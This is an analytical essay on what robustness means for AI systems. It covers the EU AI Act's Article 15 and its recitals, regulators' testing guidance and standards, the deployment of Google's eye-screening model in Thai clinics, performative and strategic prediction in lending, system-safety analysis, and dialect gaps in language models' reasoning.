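The OECD explains robustness as the ability to "withstand or overcome adverse conditions". Overcoming a condition can include failing and then recovering, which many engineers would call resilience. The OECD refers to existing law in areas such as consumer protection for the meaning of "unreasonable" safety risks, and leaves governments to determine how far that law applies to AI. Under the same principle, the OECD calls for mechanisms that strengthen "information integrity" where technically feasible, while respecting freedom of expression. These mechanisms are meant to protect the information people receive rather than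 the AI system's performance. But the principle's heading also includes security and safety, so the OECD isn't necessarily counting information integrity as a kind of robustness.

Policy documents also differ on how robustness relates to reliability. The European experts' 2018 draft treated reliability, accuracy and resistance to attack as parts of robustness, so under its definition a system that performs consistently but poorly can't be robust. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), citing the quality standard ISO/IEC 25059, says that robustness is often considered a part of reliability instead.

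### What the AI Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) makes robustness a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act's list of definitions does not include robustness, though it defines an AI system's performance as the ability to achieve its intended purpose.

The EU AI Act's main provision on robustness is Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. High-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks to an "appropriate level", and must stay that way for as long as they are in use. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans.

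Article 15 singles out errors that arise from a system's "interaction with natural persons or other systems". Natural persons are human beings. Suppose a recruiter types an applicant's year of birth, 1987, into the field for years of experience. The recruitment software should detect the mistake and ask for a correction. The Act makes a technical system's ability to withstand such human errors part of a legal duty.

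Providers must take "technical and organisational measures" to make a system resilient, so people can also contribute to its robustness. For example, a rule might require a recruiter to read every application whose format the software can't process properly. The company may then still find a good applicant whom the software would have missed.

*The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes an earlier draft of the article, which did not mention organisational measures. It stated that high-risk systems "shall be resilient" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The legislators later softened this to "as resilient as possible", presumably because no provider can prevent every error from having an effect. They also removed the phrase "in the light of their intended purpose" from the article's opening paragraph. But according to Recital 74, which *On the Challenges of Using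 LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes, the appropriate level of robustness still depends on a system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law's aims. They don't create duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 75 describes technical robustness as resilience to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" that may result from limitations in the system or its environment. It suggests that a system might safely stop when it detects certain anomalies or operates outside predetermined boundaries.

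A system that stops does not maintain its performance, so it would fail the ISO/IEC definition. It could still be robust under Recital 75 if stopping prevents harm, which depends on the people around the system. If a model that warns nurses about deteriorating patients shuts down, the patients are safe only if the nurses know about it and check on them more often. The provider can build the shutdown mechanism, but the hospital has to organise the extra checks.

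Recital 27 lists the seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines, including "technical robustness and safety". It explains this requirement as "robustness in the case of problems", resilience against attempts to alter a system for unlawful use, and minimal unintended harm. The explanation again uses the word "robustness" itself. The recital omits the guidelines' phrase about a social perspective.

Article 15 refers to "robustness", while Recitals 27 and 75 refer to "technical robustness". In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) ask whether the Act therefore also recognises a non-technical kind of robustness. They describe the wording of Recital 27 as a remnant of the guidelines. If they are right, the word "technical" is weak evidence that legislators had two kinds in mind. The Act's reference to organisational measures is better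 evidence that robustness involves more than software.

Nolte and colleagues also point out a tension between requiring an "appropriate" level of robustness and requiring a system to be "as resilient as possible". A provider might consider its software robust enough for its purpose even though a second, independent model would catch a few more errors. If the software has to be as resilient as possible, the provider may need to add the second model, and perhaps a third. The sensible reading is that a provider should make a system as resilient as it can without defeating the system's purpose, and Recital 74 supports this. For example, software that gave every applicant the same score would withstand every error in their CVs, but it would fail the accuracy requirement. This reading still doesn't settle how much money or accuracy a provider should give up for resilience.

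### Accidents and attacks

The EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirements cover what machine-learning researchers call adversarial robustness. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The attacks it lists include manipulating training data and using "adversarial examples".

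Nolte and colleagues therefore distinguish the two legal terms by whether the cause of failure is unintentional (robustness) or deliberate (cybersecurity). A photograph blurred by rain would be a matter of robustness, while one that an attacker had altered would be a matter of cybersecurity.

Not everyone who writes about the Act follows this division. In its discussion of Article 15, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" to mean a system's ability to keep working as intended when users or others try to get around its safeguards. AESIA has separate guides for robustness and cybersecurity, but says that protection from adversarial attacks contributes to a system's robustness.

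The choice of word can matter in practice, because the duties differ. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against accidental errors, while it "shall be resilient" against attacks, with technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Some cases are hard to place in either group. For example, a job applicant might learn that the software rates CVs higher if they contain the word "leadership", and use it nine times in hers. She does this on purpose, but it's hard to call her an attacker, because she is allowed to write her CV as she likes. A provider who tests only for typing errors and hackers would miss this kind of case.

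### Feedback loops

Article 15 has a separate rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after they reach the market. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. This is stricter than the earlier draft, which only required providers to address the biased outputs with appropriate measures. The legislators loosened the rule on errors and faults, however.

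Such a loop can arise in recruitment software. Suppose a company hires only applicants who score above 70, and the software learns from how those hires perform. If it initially scores people who have taken a career break too low, the company hires hardly any of them, so the software receives almost no data that could correct the mistake. Its predictions about the people who are hired may remain accurate throughout, in which case a provider who checks only that accuracy won't notice the loop.

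The rule applies to systems that "continue to learn". It's less clear whether it applies when a provider sells a fixed model and replaces it every year with one trained on the latest hiring records, although the same loop can develop more slowly that way.

It's also debatable whether avoiding biased feedback is part of robustness or a separate duty. Article 15 puts the rule on feedback in the same paragraph as the duty to be resilient to errors. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which divides the article into eight requirements, lists "lack of robustness" and "self-reinforcing bias through feedback loops" as separate sources of risk. On that reading, a system could be robust and still break the rule on feedback. If avoiding bias is part of robustness, the Act already requires robust systems to protect a social value. The text allows both readings, and the provider must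 comply with the rule either way.

### A regulator's advice on testing

AESIA wrote its robustness guide as part of a Spanish pilot project in which companies and regulators prepared for the Act. The guide is not legally binding, and the agency last revised it on 10 December 2025. According to the guide, one aim of robustness is to preserve the accuracy a system achieved in training and testing, especially on new inputs within its intended domain.

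AESIA breaks robustness down into several properties. "Relevance", for example, concerns how strongly each input affects the output. Testing it can show whether a model's accuracy depends on the right factors, such as the lungs in an X-ray rather than a hook at the edge of the image. "Reachability" concerns whether a system that acts in several steps can reach its goals and avoid failure states. The guide's definitions of "stability" and "sensitivity" are harder to tell apart, because both concern how much the output may change when the input does. AESIA associates stability with classification and sensitivity with tasks such as estimating a quantity, but uses "sensitivity" in its main example, which is a classifier.

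The classifier in that example detects false complaints. AESIA worries that a few keywords might make it misclassify a complaint. The tester selects equal numbers of complaints labelled true and false, replaces 5 per cent of the words in each with random Spanish words, and checks whether the classifier's answers stay much the same.

The test can reveal whether the classifier depends too heavily on single words, but replacing a word can change the correct answer, a weakness La Malfa and Kwiatkowska criticised in word-swapping tests. People who describe the same robbery differently also don't choose their words at random. A better test of how the classifier handles these differences would include several honest accounts of the same event, written by complainants of different ages and levels of education.

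AESIA considers it especially serious for the classifier to label a true complaint as false, because the complaint may then not be handled properly. An overall rate of changed answers doesn't distinguish this error from the reverse. Suppose the tester alters 1,000 true and 1,000 false complaints, and 40 answers change, a rate of 2 per cent. Somebody may waste time investigating if all 40 are false complaints that the classifier now accepts, but up to 40 victims may get no help if they are all true complaints that it now rejects.

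According to the guide, such tests give guarantees only for inputs close to the ones tested. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists other methods, which examine the system in operation: stress tests with extreme loads or unusual cases, monitoring for changes in the data, and "chaos engineering", in which engineers deliberately introduce faults under conditions close to real use. It puts these methods under the 2019 guidelines' heading "technical robustness and safety", although Article 15 doesn't use that phrase.

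### Why one standard may not be enough

Tamponi and colleagues want to make Freiesleben and Grote's account of robustness easier for providers to apply. They say a provider should first decide the "robustness of what", meaning which aspect of performance must stay stable, and then the "robustness to what".

They illustrate the "robustness of what" with a filter that selects videos for children. Its most important measure is precision, the share of the videos it shows that are harmless. Leaving out some harmless videos matters less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filter has to sort 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful videos, and then a new animation style becomes popular.

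| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless videos shown | 597 | 873 |
| Harmful videos shown | 3 | 27 |
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 92.3% |
| Precision | 99.5% | 97.0% |

Children now see nine times as many harmful videos, but a provider who monitored only accuracy would miss this because the filter's accuracy has gone up. For a system that detects shoplifters, Tamponi and colleagues suggest that a shop might make the opposite choice and accept more false alarms to catch most thieves, though the people it wrongly stopped might disagree about which error matters more.

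For the "robustness to what", Tamponi and colleagues name three things that help determine which disturbances are relevant:

- the use case, meaning what the system does, in which field and under what conditions
- the data, since images may be blurred while text may contain typing errors
- the model, since different kinds of model are sensitive to different changes

They compare two published studies in which researchers used neural networks to detect disease in images. In one, researchers attacked a model that detected kidney cancer in images of tissue samples, using six methods at three strengths each. In the other, researchers trained a model to detect signs of tuberculosis using chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams measured the change in AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with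 the disease than to a random patient without it.

The studies show that researchers can test similar systems in very different ways, but not that either test was sufficient. An attacker could also alter a chest X-ray, and a model for tissue samples could also fail in another country. Someone still has to judge which of these risks a particular hospital should worry about.

According to Tamponi and colleagues, current standards don't give providers enough help with that judgement. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers only neural networks, and the part that Europe has adopted is a general overview. The Commission's bodies have also given inconsistent guidance. Its research centre wants a small number of standards that apply across all sectors but are clear and prescriptive enough for specific uses, a combination that Tamponi and colleagues call "hardly feasible". The Commission's formal request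 to the standards bodies, however, allows specifications for particular fields and uses where relevant.

They propose several layers, starting with general standards that would set out shared terms and principles. Standards for each field, such as health care, would list the disturbances that can occur at each stage of a system's life. A regularly updated collection would list recommended tests, benchmarks and "sandboxes", which are supervised trials under realistic conditions. Providers could share their experience and suggest new methods for the collection.

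This would address a problem, because a standard can take years to write and a benchmark may be out of date within months. It would also give considerable influence to providers, who know their systems best but have an interest in tests that their systems will pass. Tamponi and colleagues would have the standards bodies maintain the collection. That only partly addresses this concern, because critics already object that these bodies settle value questions.

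In their background to the Act, Tamponi and colleagues summarise the European guidelines as calling for AI that is lawful, ethical and "technically robust". This wording is close to that of the 2018 draft and leaves out the social perspective that the experts added in 2019. The omission fits their definition of robustness, which is based on a system's performance. But their "use case" includes the conditions in which people work with a system, so their account still covers some of the social perspective, though not by that name.

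### Where the standard and the deadlines stand

A provider can comply with the Act without following a standard. But if it follows a "harmonised" standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, authorities presume that it meets the Act's corresponding requirements. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible, accepted the request in May 2023 and were supposed to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025. Tamponi and colleagues later gave early 2026 as the expected date.

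The most important of these standards for robustness is prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness ("pr" marks a draft). In December 2025, AESIA said it was still under development and expected it to become the basis for assessing robustness under the Act once the standards bodies formally adopted it.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 15. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. If no harmonised standard on robustness is available by then, each provider will have to choose its own disturbances and limits and defend them to the authorities. The Act also requires providers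 to state in the instructions what level of robustness they have tested and which foreseeable circumstances could affect it. A hospital could at least check whether the provider's tests included its kind of scanner.

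## Does the definition still work when people react to the system?

People change what they do in response to a system, whereas a new scanner's images don't depend on how well a model classified the last ones. Nurses find ways around a tool that slows them down, and borrowers learn what raises their credit score. Freiesleben and Grote's definition requires a specified range of changes, which is harder to provide when the changes depend partly on the system.

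### An eye test in eleven Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the result could take up to ten weeks. Google Health's model detected the disease with more than 90 per cent accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in less than ten minutes.

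*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses used the system. The researchers visited 11 clinics regularly over eight months, watched the nurses at work and interviewed them. These methods are better for finding out how a problem arises than for measuring how much it matters. The lead researcher worked for Google, so she had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

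The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to refuse poor ones, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020), a secondary account, also mentions a lack of suitable rooms.

A patient whose image the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see no sign of disease, and some spent time retaking or editing the picture. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the system sent every image to a remote server. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning, and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

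NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses also discouraged patients from taking part in the study, because patients referred on the spot might have to spend time and money on a long journey. This changed which patients the system examined, and no one could have predicted that by testing it on stored images.

Whether the system was robust to clinic conditions depends on the target. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports that, among 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, the system was 94.7 per cent accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. It found 91.4 per cent of the cases, against 84.8 per cent for the regional specialists who read the same images. Yuan and Lee (2022) wrote in a commentary, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, that these data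 support the system's "robustness".

If the target is the share of images that produce a result, the system did much worse. A 2026 review, Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, reports that the system rejected between 8 and 39 per cent of images in the accuracy study, presumably depending on the site. *AI in the "Real World"* still goes too far when it refers to the system's "failures" without qualification, because the model detected disease about as well as specialists did, even though many patients left without a result.

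### Which problems would a better model fix?

A better model would have fixed some of these problems. Developers could train it on darker and blurrier pictures. Beede (2020) suggests this in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, where she compares the model with experienced clinicians who know how to allow for the lighting. Running the model on a computer in the clinic would avoid the slow connection.

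Better photographs would also help, and their quality depends partly on who takes them. In another study of eye screening, reported in The Hospitalist, 42.5 per cent of the photographs from primary care sites were ungradable, compared with 14.5 per cent from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics employed a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the photographs at the primary care sites. The two kinds of clinic also had different patients, so training may not explain the whole gap.

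The long journeys came from a rule in the original research protocol, though, which required a referral whenever an image was ungradable. Beede's team changed the rule so that an eye specialist first reviewed the image alongside the patient's records. The model still rejected the same kinds of image, but fewer patients had to travel unnecessarily. If the target is the number of unnecessary journeys, the clinic and the specialist together could withstand bad lighting better than the model alone.

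The new rule requires specialists' time, which Thailand already lacked. The health ministry aimed to screen 60 per cent of people with diabetes every year, or 2.7 million of the 4.5 million. In the accuracy study, 31.5 per cent of patients received a referral because of eye disease, an ungradable image or poor eyesight. At that rate, the country would produce about 850,000 referrals a year. If they all went to the 200 retinal specialists, each would see about 17 new patients every working day, on top of existing ones.

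A model that accepted every image would prevent only some of these referrals, and a faster model might lengthen the queue by screening more people. Yuan and Lee conclude that success depends less on the model's accuracy than on whether the local health system has the means to improve people's health.

Freiesleben and Grote cite the Thai study among their opening examples and say the remedy in each is to make the model more robust. In Thailand, a more robust model would remedy the problem of dark photographs, but not the problems with the referral rule or the shortage of specialists.

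Status also mattered. Beede and colleagues found that nurses hoped to use the system's results to back up their own readings, which some doctors dismissed. "They don't believe us," one nurse said. A correct result might help her patients even if it only confirmed her reading, provided the doctor trusted the software more than her judgment.

### The same error in another clinic

England's national eye-screening programme still relies mainly on human graders. In a 2025 evaluation described in Retinal Physician, Rudnicka and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on images from 201,438 routine screening visits in north-east London. Each system found at least 95 per cent of the most severe cases. But they also wrongly flagged between 4.3 and 61.4 per cent of people with no visible disease, depending on the system.

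The evaluation treated the software as a first filter, with human graders checking every visit it flagged, so a false alarm would mostly waste a grader's time. If used for the 2.2 million people England screens each year, the best system would spare graders about 1.7 million visits and the worst about 572,000. In a rural clinic without graders, the same false alarm could cost a patient a day's wages. The evaluation used real patients' images, but it didn't show how graders would behave after months of working with the software. They might, for example, look less carefully at flagged images if the system flags nearly everyone.

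When patients use a system directly, the results depend heavily on how they describe their problem. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical issues with 95 per cent accuracy in the laboratory. When volunteers had to ask for help themselves, the results were worse than with a Google search, because of how they prompted the chatbots. The volunteers' wording is a disturbance in the ordinary sense, since developers can collect a few thousand real questions and test the system on them.

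People can also make the new arrangement work better than the old one. In a trial with young diabetes patients, also described in the review, every patient offered AI screening during a normal appointment completed the eye examination, compared with 22 per cent of those given a standard referral to an eye specialist. The gain came largely from sparing families a second appointment, so comparing the model's accuracy with a specialist's would have missed it.

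### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Some predictions affect the outcomes they predict, whereas a disease prediction doesn't change the lighting in the clinic. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may choose that road and fill it. In a 2020 paper, Juan Perdomo and colleagues called this "performative prediction" and worked out what happens when developers keep retraining a model on outcomes that it has influenced.

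Take an invented example. A bank predicts what percentage of a group of borrowers will default, and charges more interest when the prediction is higher. Higher interest makes the loans harder to repay. If the bank predicts θ per cent, the share who actually default is, on average,

10 + 0.5θ per cent.

The bank begins by predicting that nobody will default. Ten per cent do, so it retrains the model and predicts 10 per cent. It then charges more interest, and 15 per cent default.

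| Prediction | Actual defaults | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 |
| 10% | 15% | 5 |
| 15% | 17.5% | 2.5 |
| 17.5% | 18.75% | 1.25 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 |

Each retraining halves the distance to 20 per cent, where the prediction comes true and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. In general, if the outcome is a + bθ, the stable prediction is

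θ* = a/(1 − b)

and each retraining multiplies the distance from θ* by b. The total of 20 is also the sum 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, the same kind of series that limits a signal in a control engineer's feedback loop when the gain is below 1.

With b = 1.2, the predictions run 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and so on, and the seventh exceeds 100 per cent. Real default rates can't go that high, so the relationship must stop being linear at some point, but the bank would have ruined many borrowers before finding that point. If b is negative, the predictions swing up and down. With b = −1, they alternate between 10 and 0 for ever. A navigation app does something similar when it sends everyone to the quiet road and then, once that road is full, sends everyone back.

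Perdomo and colleagues proved a more general version. Repeated retraining settles down to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount. The other two quantities describe the loss, the number that training tries to make small. γ is its minimum curvature, and β limits how abruptly its slope can change when the model or the data change. For a squared error like the bank's, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1.

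### Stable, accurate and worse

The bank's final model is stable and predicts the default rate exactly, but twice as many people default under it as under the first model. The error fell steadily from 10 percentage points to zero, which would look like improvement if the bank tracked nothing else, while the number of people in default kept rising.

It isn't even the best model by the usual measure of error on individual loans. Record each loan as 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if not, and square the difference between that number and the prediction. When the bank predicts 0.2 and a fifth of borrowers default, the average squared error is

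0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16.

When the model predicts 0, only a tenth of borrowers default, and the average squared error is 0.1 × 1² + 0.9 × 0² = 0.10. The prediction is too low, but it keeps interest low, and loans are easier to predict when nearly everyone repays. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model, which has the smallest error on the data it has produced, from an optimal one, which has the smallest error when each model is judged on the data it would produce. The two can be the same, but retraining doesn't necessarily lead to the optimal one.

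An optimal model may not be good for anyone either, because "optimal" still refers only to prediction error. The bank might lose money if it charged nothing for risk, and it might prefer fewer, safer customers. To compare these outcomes, somebody has to decide how much the bank's profit and the borrowers' hardship matter.

The formal definition can describe the example if M stands for the prediction that the bank uses and T for the size of its error. With a tolerance of three percentage points, the bank's model fails at 0 and 10 per cent and passes from 15 to 26 per cent. But the baseline is a problem, because normal conditions here already include an interest rate that depends on an earlier prediction.

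### When people know the rule

The bank's borrowers defaulted more because higher interest left them less money, not because they were trying to influence the model. In 2016 Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied people who do try to influence a model, under the name "strategic classification". In their setup, a designer publishes a rule, and each applicant then changes her data if she gains more from a better decision than she loses by making the change.

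Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60, because people whose honest score is that high usually repay. A loan is worth £200 to an applicant, and she can raise her score, for instance by opening accounts she doesn't need, at a cost of £10 per point. She will therefore pay for up to 20 points. Everyone with an honest score of 40 or more now reaches 60, and the bank lends to many people who won't repay.

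The bank can respond by moving the threshold to 80. Only people with an honest score of at least 60 can raise it that far, so the bank lends to the same people as before anyone reacted. Hardt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about how hard it is for applicants to change their scores, a designer can compute a rule that comes close to the best possible result against them.

The bank's accuracy is robust to this behaviour, but applicants are worse off. Someone with an honest score of 70 now spends £100 to get a loan that she would previously have received without any effort. If a second group of applicants has to pay £20 per point, perhaps because they can't get free advice, they can add only 10 points, so those with honest scores from 60 to 69 are refused loans they would have repaid. Freiesleben and Grote give a similar example, in which a lending model is fair at first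 but after a few months assigns higher interest rates to marginalised groups because more privileged applicants have learned to game it.

The calculation also assumes that raising an applicant's score does not improve their chance of repaying. But applicants who raise their scores by paying off old debts do become more likely to repay. A bank that treated every reaction as a disturbance to withstand would then be resisting an improvement.

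Strategic behaviour resembles an adversarial attack in which cost, rather than distance, limits the change. An attacker may change an image by at most ε, while the applicant may change her data by as much as £200 will buy. A designer who knows what each change costs and what the decision is worth to the applicant can therefore bound her reaction in advance. If someone starts selling a service that adds a point for £2, the designer has to recalculate the bound.

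### Where to draw the boundary

The designers of the bank's model would usually leave the seller of cheap points out of their description of the system. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five mistakes of this kind, which it calls traps. The paper is about fairness, but two of the traps apply equally to robustness.

The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system in which a social criterion, such as fairness, is supposed to hold. One example is software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its developers may test the scores for fairness, but a judge decides how much weight to give them and may ignore them. A claim that court decisions are fair therefore needs evidence about how judges use the scores. Similarly, a claim that Thai patients would get results within minutes needed evidence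 about internet connections and referral rules as well as the model.

The portability trap is the failure to see that a tool designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. Programmers have good reason to value code that works anywhere, and a routine that sorts numbers works the same way on prices and ages. But setting a threshold for rejecting blurred retinal images involves a judgement about what happens after a rejection. Rejecting a doubtful image is cautious when a trained photographer can take another in two minutes, and much less so when the patient has to take a bus to another town.

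Results also don't automatically carry over when the people in a system change. Yuan and Lee point out that the Thai accuracy study used retina specialists as second readers, whereas the national screening programme relied on graders who aren't. If the programme kept its own graders as second readers, the study's results for the combination might not hold.

Selbst and colleagues advise widening the boundary, but any description will still leave out some of the people a system affects. A wider boundary also reduces the amount of evidence. The Thai accuracy study had 7,651 patients, which is plenty for judging a model. For a claim about how whole clinics cope, the sample size is closer to nine, because patients at one site share the same room, nurses and connection. Nine sites can reveal a serious problem, but they can't establish that fewer than one clinic in a hundred will have it.

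### Assessing the whole arrangement

*Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) draws on system safety, an approach from aviation and other dangerous industries that starts with the wide boundary. In this approach, which the engineer Nancy Leveson did much to develop, safety is an emergent property of the way components interact, and those components include people, procedures and infrastructure. Accidents happen because nothing adequately enforces the constraints that keep these interactions safe. A component can therefore contribute to harm while working perfectly, as the software in the Thai clinics did when it rejected a blurred picture, just as its developers had designed it to.

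Leveson's method of analysis, STPA, has four steps. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each might come about. An action can be unsafe if nobody takes it, if someone takes it when it does harm, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it goes on too long or stops too soon.

These categories cover quite different problems with the decision to refer a patient. A patient with severe disease may get no referral because the model missed the disease. A healthy patient may be referred because the room was dark. A correct referral may come too late because the upload failed and the clinic rescheduled the appointment. Follow-up may stop too soon because the hospital took the patient off its list after one missed visit. Only the first problem is an error in the model's diagnosis.

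STPA doesn't produce a number comparable to an accuracy rate, and its results depend on what the analysts know. A team in California might not have thought of nurses advising patients to stay out of the study, though it probably would have if two of those nurses had been on the team. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to set up channels for such people to influence the design, not only to report complaints afterwards.

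Dobbe and colleagues have a further reason for this. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where a standard exists but the system has yet to learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where no agreed standard exists yet. Someone can find out how many ungradable images a nurse produces in an hour by counting them. But there may be no agreed answer to how many unnecessary journeys are acceptable to prevent one case of blindness, and collecting more images won't supply one. Dobbe and colleagues conclude that the people affected have to deliberate about it. They can't promise that deliberation will end in agreement, or that patients will have as much influence as the ministry and the software company.

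The result would be a "sociotechnical specification". Like an ordinary specification, it would define the system's inputs, outputs, internal model and objective, but it would also state whom the system is meant to serve, what its purpose is, and how others will evaluate it and hold it to account. For the Thai clinics, it might have included a limit on unnecessary journeys and named the person who could suspend automatic referrals.

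Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, applies the idea to fleets of self-driving vehicles. Engineers often work on separate parts of the problem, such as vision and route planning, and assume that solving each part will solve driving. Gilbert objects that a fleet does more than drive. A single car that takes a short cut through a residential street saves its passenger two minutes. If the same software directs 5,000 cars, it can make that street as busy as a main road, so the company running the fleet is in effect managing the city's traffic.

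Gilbert proposes measuring "known unknowns", features of the driving environment that planners know will matter even though they can't say how. The fleet's operators would monitor stand-ins for these features and include them in what the routing software optimises. He thinks the fleet's performance could count as "robustly good" only if they did this. In the residential street, a stand-in might be the number of cars that pass a school between 8 and 9 a.m. That number can be a target with a tolerance like any other, although residents and passengers may disagree about where to set it.

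### Which reactions can anyone list in advance?

Many social disturbances exist before the system is installed. Before installing an eye-screening system, a ministry could record for a month how bright each room is, how fast the connection runs and how many patients a nurse photographs in an hour. It could then test the system across the recorded range, with some margin. These conditions come from budgets and staffing, but they are no harder to list than fog, so the definition works as usual.

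Some reactions begin only after the system is in use, but follow a mechanism that someone can estimate. The lender can charge randomly chosen groups different rates and measure how defaults respond, although borrowers may reasonably object to the experiment. It can also find out what an extra point on a score costs. The robustness claim then has to include the estimated reaction and the range over which the lender measured it, because knowing what happens when predicted default rates rise from 5 to 15 per cent is little help if a recession pushes them to 40.

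Other reactions involve people inventing something new. Gilbert notes that the idea of a jaywalker arose only after cars had changed how roads worked. Nobody could have listed jaywalking as a disturbance for a road in 1890, because walking across the street was what people did there. Self-driving fleets may create activities of this kind too. The formula has no usable domain for them, since its D has to contain changes that someone can describe. Adding "and anything else people might do" to D would make the claim impossible to test and almost certainly false.

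Operators can instead watch for such reactions and decide beforehand who may change or stop the system when they appear. This is closer to resilience than to robustness. Beede's team did something like this when it rewrote the referral rule midway through the study.

A pilot project can miss some reactions because they depend on scale. Fifty self-driving cars in a large city won't clog a residential street, and hardly anyone will change their habits because of them. Even if traffic stays normal during the pilot, the operator won't know what would happen with 5,000 cars.

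## Can fairness or moral conduct be what stays stable?

People affected by an AI system's decisions may care more about whether it treats them fairly than about its overall accuracy. Researchers have found ways to measure fairness, how stable moral verdicts are, and how closely an agent keeps to the goal its designers intended. A robustness claim can be about any of these, provided someone first decides what counts as fair, as a right verdict, or as the intended goal.

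### The same problem in two dialects

African American Vernacular English (AAVE) is a dialect with its own grammar and turns of phrase. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models handle it as well as standard English. They hired 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning. The speakers checked that each other's versions sounded natural, and people who didn't speak the dialect checked that no essential information was missing, so both versions of a problem have the same right answer. On average, the models of late 2024 solved 59.7 per cent of the problems in standard English and 52.9 per cent in AAVE.

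In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) repeated the test on eight newer models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, using a corrected set of 1,200 pairs. All 16 comparisons favoured standard English, by between 1.5 and 5.7 percentage points.

| Model | Standard English | AAVE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 |
| Llama 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 |
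| Llama 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 |

GPT-5.5 makes about a third more mistakes in AAVE, where its error rate rises from 8.9 to 12.0 per cent. The disadvantage doesn't hold for every kind of task. Qwen 8B did better on planning problems in AAVE, solving 74.7 per cent against 68.9.

The experiment can be read as a test of robustness in which accuracy is the target and dialect is the disturbance. With a tolerance of five points, GPT-5.5 passes and Llama 8B fails. But the same figures also compare how well the models serve two groups of people, and Lin and colleagues concluded from them that the models are both brittle and unfair.

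Brittleness alone wouldn't make a model unfair. If typing errors also lowered a model's score by three points, nearly everyone would be affected, though some people, such as those with dyslexia, would be affected more. The drop from dialect affects the same people every time, for a reason unrelated to the problem they want solved. It also seems to be due to more than unusual text. Lin and colleagues added errors to the standard English problems until they were harder for three models to predict than the AAVE versions, and the two larger models still did worse on AAVE. In Yang's tests on smaller models, AAVE lowered scores by 3.1 points on average, while random character changes and translation into other languages lowered them by at most 1.2.

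AAVE speakers can't easily avoid the loss either. Lin and colleagues told models to rephrase each problem in standard English before solving it. This generally raised the AAVE scores, but they stayed below the scores for standard English problems solved without rephrasing. The models also produced more text, which makes each answer more expensive.

A developer who didn't intend the gap may deserve less blame, but the software still gives AAVE speakers wrong answers. The developer might add that many English speakers also have trouble understanding AAVE. That comparison could help a school choose between software and a human tutor, but both might be unfair. The case for calling the gap unfair is strong because the question, the right answer and the price are the same, and only the speaker's dialect differs. It is harder to say how small the gap would have to be before the objection no longer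 applied. A point or two might not matter in a quiz app, but it could matter a lot in software that explains how to take medicine.

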